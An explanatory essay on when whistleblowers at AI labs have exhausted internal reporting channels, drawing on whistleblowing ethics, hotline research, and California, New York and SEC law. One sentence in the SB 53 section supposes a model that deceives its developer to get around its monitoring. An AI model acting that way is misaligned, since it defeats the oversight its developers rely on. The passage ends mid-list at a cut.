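# When internal reporting channels at AI labs count as exhausted

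## What does it mean to exhaust internal channels?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it from inside an organisation. Definitions vary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists elements that most share: an insider reveals non-public information about illegal or immoral activity, goes around the usual chain of command, and intends to get the problem solved. Writers on the ethics of whistleblowing have long held that employees should use the channels inside the organisation before they report outside it. This is the exhaustion condition. Philosophers developed it with large industrial organisations in mind, arguing over cases such as the Ford Pinto and the Challenger space shuttle. It is now also relevant to people who work at AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

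Suppose an engineer at a lab believes that her company released a model without running one of the safety tests its own policy requires. She tells her manager, and a month later nothing has happened. Most people would probably say she hasn't yet done enough to report the problem outside the company, as would a strict reader of the best-known rule in the field. But what else she must do first, if anything, depends a good deal on whose version of the rule she follows.

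### Internal, external and public

An internal channel is any route inside the company for raising a concern: a manager, a safety or compliance team, a hotline, senior leadership, or the board and its committees. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot 2022) distinguishes external reports, which go to a body such as a regulator, from public disclosures, which go to the press or the public. Tyler Shultz made an external report in 2015 when he told a state regulator that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about its products. Jeff Morris made a public disclosure when he went to the media in 2013. According to *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic 2023), he did so only after spending five years trying and failing to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator to deal with planners who were giving harmful advice to elderly customers.

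*Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes the same order for hospitals as Morris does (company, then regulator, then press), with the media involved only in some cases. But writers differ on which channels count as internal. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls a disclosure external when it falls outside approved channels. Thomas Drake, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), took his complaint about domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress, and Delmas describes all of this as internal and lawful. Under Boot's scheme, the approach to Congress looks external. So a claim that someone "went outside" without exhausting internal channels can depend entirely on how "internal" is defined.

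The distinction matters for the engineer because the classic rule concerns going public. Boot thinks public disclosure raises the most ethical questions of the three. That seems right, because a newspaper story is hard to take back, whereas a regulator can check a complaint in confidence and drop it if it is wrong. It would be odd if she had to take exactly the same steps before calling a regulator in confidence as before giving an interview to a reporter.

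### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George wrote this rule for engineers and other workers in large corporations who have information about the safety of a product. Lee (2006) reproduces it in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. In substance, it runs as follows.

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employees have made their concerns known to their superiors.
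3. If they got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels available within the corporation, including the board of directors.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

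An employee who meets conditions 1 to 3 is morally permitted to go public, and one who meets all five is obliged to. Conditions 2 and 3 make up the exhaustion condition, so on the strict reading an employee who skips it has no right to speak publicly yet, let alone a duty to.

Applied to the engineer, this gives a clear answer. She has met condition 2. She has not met condition 3, because the safety team, the executives and the board have heard nothing. (Condition 1 is also less certain than it looks. A skipped test is not itself a harm, and she would need some reason to think that the untested model is dangerous.)

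Novakovic's version of the list requires documented evidence for permission, while Lee's requires it only for obligation. An engineer whose proof is on company servers that she may not copy from could therefore meet Lee's conditions for permission but not Novakovic's.

"No satisfaction" is also ambiguous. It might mean that her superiors ignored her, or that they looked into the matter and disagreed. *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson from a TU Delft course for engineers, gives a more exact version. The employee must have made clear both the threat and her objection to it, and must have concluded that the superior "will do nothing effective". By this wording, a passing remark after a meeting is too little to count as a report, and a manager who replies sympathetically but changes nothing has not dealt with it. But "effective" does not settle what she should think if the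 manager investigates and decides, with reasons, that the test was unnecessary.

### The rule was never absolute

Read literally, condition 3 requires every worried employee to go to the board of directors. But De George called his list "a rule of thumb", and the fuller wording that Novakovic reports is less strict. In that wording, exhausting the internal procedures "usually" involves taking the matter up the managerial ladder, and the employee goes to the board if necessary and possible.

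TU Delft's version goes further by requiring the employee to have exhausted the other internal procedures, or at least to have used as many of them "as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable". The lesson credits the whole list to De George, but this clause appears to come from the philosopher Michael Davis. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Davis set out what he called the standard theory in order to attack it, and proposed a rival theory in which the point of speaking out is to avoid complicity in the wrong. If the clause is his, even a critic of the standard theory read its requirement to exhaust internal procedures as qualified.

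The clause replaces a fixed sequence of steps with a judgement about proportion, which depends on the danger to others and the engineer's own safety. If the untested model is a prototype that nobody will use for six months, she has time to go to the safety team, the executives and the board. If it is already running in hospitals, each further step leaves patients at risk for longer, so she can reasonably be expected to take fewer. Her own safety is harder to assess, because the wording leaves unclear whether safety means only physical safety and liberty or also covers a job, a visa and a career. Very few corporate employees could ever rely on this factor under the narrow reading, but most could under the wide one, since almost any serious complaint carries some risk to one's career.

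TU Delft's lesson then somewhat undercuts the qualifying clause by closing with the advice that engineers should try to resolve the matter inside the organisation before they may make it public. The rule may have come to sound stricter than it is because the qualification is easy to lose in a summary.

The other classic versions also allow exceptions. In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) identifies the "received account" of whistleblowing with De George and Norman Bowie, and defends it against Davis. Under Bowie's version, an employee must exhaust all internal channels for dissent before going public, except in special circumstances. The employee must also have a proper moral motive and some chance of success.

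The philosopher Sissela Bok says more about what the special circumstances might be in *The Morality of Whistle-Blowing*, which starts from the conflict between a professional's loyalties and the duty to protect the public. She regards whistleblowing as dissent that carries an accusation, and wants it to remain a last resort because accusations do damage. But she accepts that an employee may bypass the regular channels when they do not fit the problem, when there is no time to go through them, or when the institution is so corrupt or coercive that it would silence anyone who used them.

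Later writers agree that there are exceptions and disagree about how sure the employee has to be. Three thresholds show the spread:

- William Black, a former US savings-and-loan regulator who blew the whistle himself, would have public employees go first to the responsible oversight bodies unless the threat to public safety is imminent. Nadler and Schulman, in *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector*, quote him with approval.
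- Jones, in *Whistleblowing*, a set of university lecture notes, excuses employees who are "reasonably certain" that the company will not act.
- Delmas asks only for reasons to think that lawful attempts would be useless or counterproductive.

Delmas sets the lowest threshold of these, which is surprising because her subject is the illegal leaking of state secrets, where one would expect the strongest demand to try other routes first. If a strict last-resort rule is too strong even for those leaks, it is hard to see why it should apply to an engineer who wants to report a skipped test.

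### James's objection

In *Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Gene James (1980) defined whistleblowing as an attempt by a present or former member of an organisation to bring its illegal or socially harmful activities to public attention, openly or anonymously. He raised a more basic objection, that going through internal channels first can defeat this attempt, because it exposes the employee to retaliation and gives the people responsible time to cover up what they did.

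This could happen to the engineer. Only a handful of people know that the test did not run, so even an anonymous note to the hotline would make her a suspect. If the manager dropped the test, her report warns him, and he can cut off her access to the evaluation logs or have someone run the test late and file the result as though it had been there all along. By the time she reaches the board, she may have nothing to show. In that case, following De George's condition 3 would have made her lose the documents she needs to meet condition 4.

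Drake's case is an extreme example of the first half of the objection. He followed the reporting procedure for intelligence employees, and four years later he gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 but dropped those charges just before trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. According to Delmas, the FBI harassed three colleagues who had also used lawful means. These cases show that a formal, statutory channel is not necessarily safe, though they involve only a handful of people at one intelligence agency and so cannot show how often internal reports end badly at ordinary companies.

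Defenders of the rule have mostly responded to the objection by allowing exceptions. A research guide from EBSCO gives the usual position, which is that employees should report internally first whenever possible, unless someone is in immediate danger or the report would give the employer the chance to remove evidence. Tom Devine, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that more than 90 per cent of employees go to their boss first anyway, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Devine likewise concluded that the law should make it safe to do so, and should let people go public where there is a conflict of interest or obstruction of justice inside the institution. Defenders can also argue that the engineer may be mistaken. Perhaps another team ran the test under a different name, and the engineer could have found this out by asking one question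 internally.

This reply answers the strict version of James's objection, which would drop the exhaustion condition altogether. But it concedes most of what James wanted, and it leaves the employee with a difficult judgement. A captured channel, meaning one that depends on or is controlled by the people complained of, looks the same as a sound one on the company's intranet. She usually has to decide whether to trust it before she has seen it handle a report.

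### Exhausted or excused

People often confuse two meanings of "she had exhausted her internal channels." It can mean that she tried the channels and they did not deal with the concern, so they are exhausted by use, or that she was justified in not trying them, so the exhaustion condition is excused. The clause in TU Delft's version covers both, which makes it humane but not very precise.

Peter Buxtun is a fairly clear example of exhaustion by use. He worked for the US Public Health Service, which was running the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. He filed two official protests with the division responsible before he leaked the story to the *Washington Star*. By contrast, Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, made no attempt to go up the chain, according to Delmas, so his only possible defence on this point is an excuse for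 not trying. Delmas thinks Snowden has one because he knew what had happened to Drake and the others, which means that other people's failed attempts can count in favour of someone who made none.

Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who passed documents to WikiLeaks, falls somewhere between. When Manning told a superior about a case of detention and possible torture by the Iraqi police, the superior told her to "drop it". Delmas counts this as a sign of good faith but declines to say that it justified the leaks. The engineer with the silent manager is in much the same position, having tried one channel when several others remain.

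The engineer needs different evidence for each claim. To show that she exhausted the channels by using them, she needs a record of what she reported, to whom, when, and what response she got. To show that she was excused from using them, she needs evidence about who controls the channels, how earlier complaints were handled, and how soon the harm might occur. She can also combine the two claims if her manager's response gives her good reason to distrust the people above him. One month of silence from one manager is not proof of either claim.

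Both claims are harder to assess at AI labs. Few people outside a lab can see what its unreleased models do or which tests it ran on them, so when the internal channels fail, there may be nobody else who could notice. The executives who would hear the engineer's complaint also often set the release schedule that left no time for the test.

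## Why report inside the company first?

Whether the executives' control of the schedule matters depends on what an internal report is for. There are several reasons for reporting inside the company first, and each depends on a different fact about the company, so some can apply when others don't. Writers on whistleblowing tend to give these reasons together, as if one implied the rest.

### Loyalty and harm to the employer

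According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many business ethicists hold that employees have a pro tanto duty of loyalty to their firms, meaning a duty that stronger duties can outweigh. Going to a journalist breaches this duty and so needs a justification, and having tried the company first is part of one. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, describe a similar duty to fellow employees, who might not approve of the disclosure.

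The philosopher Ronald Duska denies that employees owe their company loyalty, because he sees employment as only an exchange of labour for money. If he is right, loyalty gives the engineer no reason to report internally first. But a public accusation can damage a company's reputation, eliminate jobs and reduce shareholder value, as Kline notes, and most of the people who would lose those jobs had nothing to do with the skipped test. Even if the engineer owes the company nothing, she can still think that she should choose the less damaging of two ways to fix a problem.

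This version works only if reporting internally could also fix the problem, and it could not if the executives would read her report and change nothing. Loyalty in the fuller sense also depends on the leaders acting on the company's behalf. The engineer is complaining that somebody broke the company's own testing policy, so it is far from obvious that keeping quiet would be loyal. Kumar and Santoro, who write mainly about government secrets, think disclosure is unjustified where an organisation has an established procedure for employees' concerns, but can be legitimate where there is enough evidence that top officials are complicit or that the procedure cannot correct the wrong.

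### Catching the employee's mistakes

The engineer may be wrong about the test, and someone inside the company may be able to tell her so. Kumar and Santoro set out and criticise a strong version of this argument, which the political theorist Rahul Sagar makes about state secrets. Sagar argues that an official who leaks has only some of the relevant information. She may not know what constraints the decision-makers faced or what the disclosure will cause, and he concludes that without enough information she should defer to the executive's secrecy.

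Kumar and Santoro reply that Sagar's standard is too demanding, since everyone who chooses under uncertainty has partial information, and so no whistleblower could ever judge that a disclosure was right. That seems correct as an argument against a ban on disclosure. It is a much weaker objection to the more modest point that a person with partial information should ask someone who has more, when asking is easy and safe.

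Here the engineer needs a reader who is competent and independent, but not necessarily powerful. A colleague on the safety team who can open the evaluation logs could settle the matter in an afternoon, even with no say over the release. An executive who cancelled the test and now tells her it was unnecessary has given her very little information, because he would probably say so whether or not it was true. This reason is also weaker when the engineer is herself the company's leading expert on the test. A competent outsider could check her concern just as well if the company shared the logs, so this is a reason to get a second opinion, but only sometimes a reason to get it inside the company.

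### Speed

The people who run a release can delay it immediately. A regulator has to open a case, request documents and work out whether it has authority over the matter, and a newspaper can only embarrass the company into acting.

All of this assumes that the report reaches someone with the power and the will to act. Kyle Welch, a George Washington University professor who studies internal reporting, gives the example of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*. He says its board members were savvy and accomplished, but someone had cut from their presentation the scenario analysis that would have warned them. Directors typically get their information from the managers they are supposed to monitor, so a board with the power, and perhaps the will, to stop something may never learn about it.

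An engineer has one less reason to report internally if the company has no independent expert. If nobody at the company is willing to act, speed is no longer a reason to report internally but a reason not to, because the model stays in use while the engineer goes through each internal step.

### Fairness, secrecy and candour

One reason to report internally first is fairness to the accused manager, who should get the chance to explain himself before his name appears in a newspaper. That hearing is fair only if someone else decides what happens next. He needs the chance only once, so if the engineer has put the accusation to him clearly and he has not replied in a month, she has largely met this requirement, though she may still have other obligations to the company. Kumar and Santoro's conditions for a justified disclosure give him some protection whichever route she takes, because they rule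 out claims that she knows are false or that lack adequate evidence. A regulator that investigates in confidence also gives him some protection.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to report internally in some cases than in others. Sagar points out that leaks can expose intelligence sources and put lives at risk. AI labs also hold sensitive material, such as test results that show how to get dangerous instructions out of a model. Reporting internally protects such material only if the report contains it and the outside recipient could not be trusted with it. The sentence "the company did not run this test" contains no such material, so secrecy gives this engineer almost no reason to report internally first. It would be a serious reason for a colleague whose evidence was the dangerous output itself.

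Reporting internally first can help preserve candour throughout the company. Researchers write frank doubts about a model in internal documents because they expect colleagues to argue with them, and they may stop if those documents end up in the press. Sagar makes a parallel claim about government, which he thinks cannot function without loyalty and trust among its members. This reason applies only if employees are still candid with each other. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) reports that many people had come to think leaking anonymously might be wiser than using official channels if the law did not protect them. In a company where employees think this way, frank discussion has already stopped, so an external report can do it little further damage.

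### How the reasons come apart

Suppose the engineer could approach either a safety researcher who can read the logs but cannot stop the release, or the executive who cancelled the test. Four of the reasons apply differently to these two people.

| Reason | Safety researcher | Executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less harm to the employer | Only if the researcher can get someone else to act | Only if he is willing to change course |
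| Catching mistakes | Applies in full | Weak, because he has a stake in the answer |
| Speed | Does not apply | He has the power but perhaps not the will |
| Fairness to the accused | Does not apply | Applies until he has had a chance to answer |

She therefore has a good reason to ask the researcher. If the researcher confirms that nobody ran the test, her main remaining reason to approach the executive is to give him a chance to respond, and one email would do that. She would have to weigh this against James's worry that the email would also warn him. A rule that required her to contact both people, or excused her from contacting either, would probably be wrong about one of them.

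### Harm and complicity

How much each reason matters depends on the purpose of whistleblowing. De George thinks its purpose is to prevent harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes his view, an employee may speak out when doing so will prevent harm to society, because the duty to prevent harm outweighs loyalty. Whether she must speak out also depends on how likely she is to succeed and how much she would have to sacrifice, since nobody has to make a huge sacrifice for an attempt that will probably fail.

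De George applies this limit to going public, but it should probably apply to internal reports too. Kumar and Santoro imagine someone who reports a corruption ring through an internal channel overseen by a committee that lacks independence or is involved in the corruption. If he knows how poor his chances are, they say, he takes an unreasonable risk of retaliation, and his motive is noble but his act is one "of mere testimony". On a harm-based view, an engineer has no more duty to report internally than to talk to the press if neither would prevent any harm.

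Davis thought the known facts about whistleblowers included "a flood of exceptions" to the standard theory. Kline lists Davis's objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Roughly, whistleblowers suffer heavily for doing something the theory treats as a duty only when the burden is bearable, they often reveal wrongs that are not clearly harms, and they often fail to prevent anything. Davis tested his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the *Challenger* disaster. The shuttle had already been destroyed, so preventing that harm could not have justified his testimony.

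Under Davis's alternative, the complicity theory, an employee must blow the whistle when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. The theory matters most for an employee who is helping to do what she objects to. Suppose the engineer maintains the software that serves the untested model to customers. On De George's view, the drawback of waiting another month for an answer is whatever harm the model does in that time, which may be none, but on Davis's view she is contributing to the wrong throughout that month.

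Internal channels still matter. If a report to the safety team gets the model withdrawn, her work stops contributing to the wrong and she no longer has anything she must reveal. But how long she can wait for the report to work depends on her own part in the wrong as well as on how soon someone might get hurt.

Davis's theory has odd results in other cases. A colleague in another department who learns about the test by accident contributes nothing to the release, and so has no duty under the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it also excludes anyone who has already left the firm. The engineer could therefore end her duty by resigning, even if the untested model stayed in use. Kline's main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even when disclosures do companies considerable damage. They presumably do so because they care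 more about learning of the danger than about whether an engineer's conscience is clear. De George seems to be right about why the public should want to hear from employees, as does Davis about why some of them cannot wait.

### Reporting as part of the job

De George and Davis both treat whistleblowing as something an individual does when normal life at the company has broken down. The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think this is only half the subject. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they separate "Extrema Ratio" (last resort) views, which concern an individual's extraordinary act of conscience, from "Deontic" views, which treat whistleblowing as an ordinary duty that lets an organisation correct itself. In their earlier book, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), they argued that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an organisation's practices of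 public accountability, but that as personal dissent it can be praiseworthy without being a duty.

Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that the roles in an organisation interlock, so it functions only if everyone performs their role properly, and one person's wrongdoing is a failure of the whole. An employee who calls attention to it is often simply doing her job. In *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, Bocchiola and Ceva (2021) call this a "normalized resort" to whistleblowing and contrast it with the model of civil disobedience.

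On this view, the engineer who asks why nobody ran the test needs no special courage or justification. The view also gives her a better reason than loyalty to start inside the company, because the people in the relevant roles should answer for how they used them. But if she has a duty to raise the question, somebody has a duty to answer it, and a company that leaves her waiting indefinitely has failed in that duty.

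Jing objects that the account presupposes a transparent, well-functioning organisation in which wrongdoing is a one-off. It fits badly where secrecy is part of the organisation's purpose, as at the CIA or the KGB. AI labs are not intelligence agencies, but they keep a great deal secret for commercial and security reasons. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a reply to a related theory by Ceva and Ferretti, argues instead that whistleblowing should remain a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist unjust practices and so in their responsibility. This seems true of labs too. We can reasonably expect a head of safety, who can get a meeting with the chief executive, to persist more with internal reporting than a first-year engineer.

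Ceva and Dorota Mokrosinska partly answer Jing's objection in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* (2022). They extend the duty to answer for institutional failures to every member of a well-ordered society. In their view, the press has no special status here but is sometimes best placed to start a correction. If so, an employee who goes outside a company that cannot correct itself is continuing the same practice of accountability with different people.

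### Rawls on the last resort

A well-known source in political philosophy for the idea of a last resort is section 57 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where John Rawls discusses civil disobedience. He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. In the extract published as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he requires that the dissenters have already made the normal appeals to the majority in good faith and failed.

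He adds that they need not have exhausted the legal means, because they can always repeat a normal appeal. It is enough that the majority has shown itself "immovable or apathetic", so that "further attempts may reasonably be thought fruitless". Even this requirement is only a presumption. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, for example, nobody could expect the believers to petition first.

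The same problem arises in a company, where an employee can always send one more email. A rule that required employees to literally exhaust internal channels would in effect ban reporting outside the company. Rawls's test is a moral version of the futility exception, the rule that nobody has to try a remedy with no reasonable prospect of working. The test is still demanding, because it depends on how the recipients of the reports have actually behaved.

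Rawls was writing about citizens of a nearly just democracy, so the comparison with employees is loose. The engineer cannot vote for the board, and a report to a regulator often breaks no law, so she has less to justify than a protester who blocks a road. But unlike most citizens, she chose to join and can leave. On balance, the requirement to try other means first should probably be lighter for her, at least for a confidential external report.

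Rawls treats refusal differently. He holds that a soldier need not carry out inherently evil orders while he waits for an appeal to a higher authority. If the manager told the engineer to sign a statement that the test had taken place, she could likewise refuse at once, without first exhausting internal channels. Refusing would also end that part of her complicity without disclosing anything outside the company.

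Rawls sets a further condition on civil disobedience that writers on whistleblowing seldom use. If many groups have equally good grounds for it and all act on them, they may overwhelm the public forum. Regulators face the same problem on a very large scale.

### Do internal systems work?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Agencies could hardly investigate all of those themselves. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for employers, and covered accounting, harassment and other personnel problems, business integrity, workplace safety, and theft. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each firm used its system by the number of reports, how much information they contained, and how often managers reviewed them. They then compared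 this with what happened to the firm afterwards.

Firms with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives effect sizes. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system was associated with 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9 per cent less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. If a typical firm paid $10 million in settlements over three years, a comparable firm that used its system one standard deviation more would have paid about $8 million.

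These are correlations, since nobody assigned busy hotlines to firms at random. The paper's best argument for a causal reading is that if a firm's underlying problems drove both reports and lawsuits, firms with more reports should have had more lawsuits, but they had fewer. Firms with busy hotlines also didn't have more external reports to regulators. This is decent evidence against the fear that many reports mean a troubled company. It is weaker evidence that the reports themselves prevented the lawsuits, because the firms with busy hotlines were also older, more profitable and better governed. Good managers might both earn their employees' trust and avoid getting sued, even if nobody acted on a report. The analysis controlled for size and industry, according to Corporate Board Member, but good management is much harder to control for.

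Other findings suggest how seriously managers take reports. Welch says in the same interview that managers opened the average report six times and were 48 per cent more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. He suggests that people with direct knowledge may be too afraid to come forward, or that people pass on second-hand information only when it is serious. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019) reports that managers reviewed allegations about management more often than ordinary personnel complaints.

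However, a company can review a report without fixing the problem. Audit Analytics also describes MiMedx, where two employees internally reported improper accounting of sales in 2016. The company denied the allegations and sued the employees. A long internal investigation later found misconduct, and the company had to correct its accounts.

The outcomes in the study also limit how far it applies to the engineer's case. A firm that hears early about theft or harassment saves money by dealing with it, so its managers have a reason to listen. They have less reason when the company gains from the conduct and strangers bear the risk, and a skipped safety test may never lead to a fine or lawsuit. Stubben and Welch report in *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* (2018) that firms whose rules give management more power over shareholders use their hotlines less. Fast-growing firms also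 use them less, and the leading AI labs are growing very fast.

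## Does the law require internal reporting first?

The law mostly does not require employees to report internally first. California, the US securities regulator and the European Union all let them take a concern straight to the authorities, as does the United Kingdom if they choose the right authority. New York is an exception.

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who make certain kinds of reports to certain recipients, but they seldom require anyone to report. A step is therefore "required" if an employee would lose that protection by skipping it.

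None of the laws discussed here goes as far as De George's third condition, which requires the employee to raise the concern through every level up to the board. The laws set their strictest conditions on public disclosure, but even before going public, an employee can usually report to a regulator instead of reporting internally.

### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), it is California's first statute aimed at high-risk AI models and the organisations behind them. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for giving information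 to any of these recipients:

- the state's Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The Act does not require an employee to report to her boss or a colleague before she contacts the Attorney General. The recipients it lists do not include the press.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities create a catastrophic risk that puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises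 this threshold as too high. The criticism is fair for warnings about danger, but an employee who reports a broken rule does not have to meet the threshold.

The Act requires a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the engineer's company promised the test in its framework and didn't run it, it has probably broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. She therefore no longer has to show that the untested model is dangerous, which was the weakest part of her case under De George's first condition.

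But she may not be a covered employee. The Act reserves that term for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. An engineer on the evaluation team probably qualifies, but one who notices a gap in the logs while maintaining the software that serves the model probably does not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

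Employees outside this group can use section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which covers workers in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She may take it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, again in any order. SB 53 expressly preserves these employees' right to use section 1102.5 to report violations of the Act. So the software engineer can also report the skipped test, if skipping it broke the law. If she works for a smaller frontier developer, which has no legal duty to follow a framework, she may have nothing unlawful to report.

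Section 1102.5 also protects a report to someone who already knows about the problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub employee had complained to the owner about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that this was a protected disclosure, although the owner learned little or nothing new from it. The engineer would therefore not lose her protection by raising the matter with the manager who dropped the test, but she might still be unable to prove that a later dismissal was retaliation.

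SB 53 also addresses part of the secrecy argument for reporting internally first, because it gives reports to the Attorney General protections that disclosures to a newspaper lack. A covered employee's report is exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing it on.

### The internal process SB 53 requires

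SB 53 does not require employees to report internally, but large frontier developers must provide a reasonable process for covered employees to anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. To use this process, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, a lower bar than the reasonable cause required for protection from retaliation. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but counts its recognition of the need for a secure channel as a step forward.

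At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that report or its response with the person accused. This exception is sensible but narrow. The Act does not specify who should run the process, so the head of the investigation may still work for the accused executive. The exception also does not cover an accused manager who is neither an officer nor a director, although that manager may well want to know who complained.

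The engineer's right to a monthly update is also limited, because the Act sets no deadline for the company to finish investigating or fix anything. The company could presumably tell her for a year that it was still looking into the matter. Even so, the updates give her a dated record of what the company knew and did, which she did not have when her manager stayed silent.

An internal report about an actual incident can trigger a firmer deadline. A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and it may discover the incident through an internal report. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These deadlines would not help the engineer, because a skipped test is not an incident, but they would help a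 colleague who had found that a model was already deceiving its developer to get around its monitoring.

Few companies were large enough for the process to be mandatory when the law took effect. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. The list has probably grown since. It depends on what companies disclose about their computing power, and employees outside the training team may not know their own company's figure.

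### New York

New York's law covers a wider range of conduct but has a stricter requirement to report internally first. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the conduct is illegal. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer by raising the matter with a supervisor.

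The legislature added several exceptions when it rewrote the section in 2021. The employee does not have to tell her supervisor first if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or a danger to the welfare of a minor. She may also skip this step if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the conduct and will not correct it, or that telling him would lead to physical harm to someone, the destruction of evidence, or other concealment.

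This exhaustion condition is much easier to meet than De George's. It requires telling only one supervisor, rather than every level of management, and it directly addresses James's worry about cover-ups. The engineer has already met it by telling her manager. If she had not told him, she could still argue that he knew, because he cancelled the test himself. She would then need some reason to believe that he would not change his mind.

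### The SEC's whistleblower programme

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the US laws that protect investors. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The programme covers violations of securities law, so a skipped safety test is covered only if it has a link to investors. Such a link might exist if the lab had told investors that every model passes the test before release.

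When the SEC wrote the rules for its whistleblower programme in 2011, employers wanted it to make internal reporting a condition of an award. The SEC declined, but it did encourage internal reporting. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as received on the day of the internal report, so she keeps her priority over a colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime. Using the company's compliance system can also increase her award. This seems better than a strict condition, because it gives employees a reason to report internally when the channel is sound but doesn't force them to use one that is compromised.

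But the Supreme Court then created a strong incentive to report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said the company had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation did not cover him, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

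Somers raised his concerns inside the company, as most ethicists would advise, and lost his Dodd-Frank claim because he had not also reported them to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still protects internal reporters at publicly traded companies, but they must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, and the remedies are smaller. Dodd-Frank lets an employee sue directly, usually within six years, for twice her lost pay. A lawyer advising an employee with evidence of securities fraud now has good reason to tell her to write to the SEC before she writes to her boss, or on the same day.

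The SEC does make one group wait. Employees whose main duties involve compliance or internal audit generally cannot receive an award for information they report, and similar limits apply to officers and directors who learn of a problem through the company's own reporting process, and to outside firms that the company hires to investigate. These people can qualify in any of three situations:

- At least 120 days have passed since they gave the information to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor. If those people already knew, the period runs from the day the employee received the information.
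- They have a reasonable basis to believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- They have a reasonable basis to believe that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.

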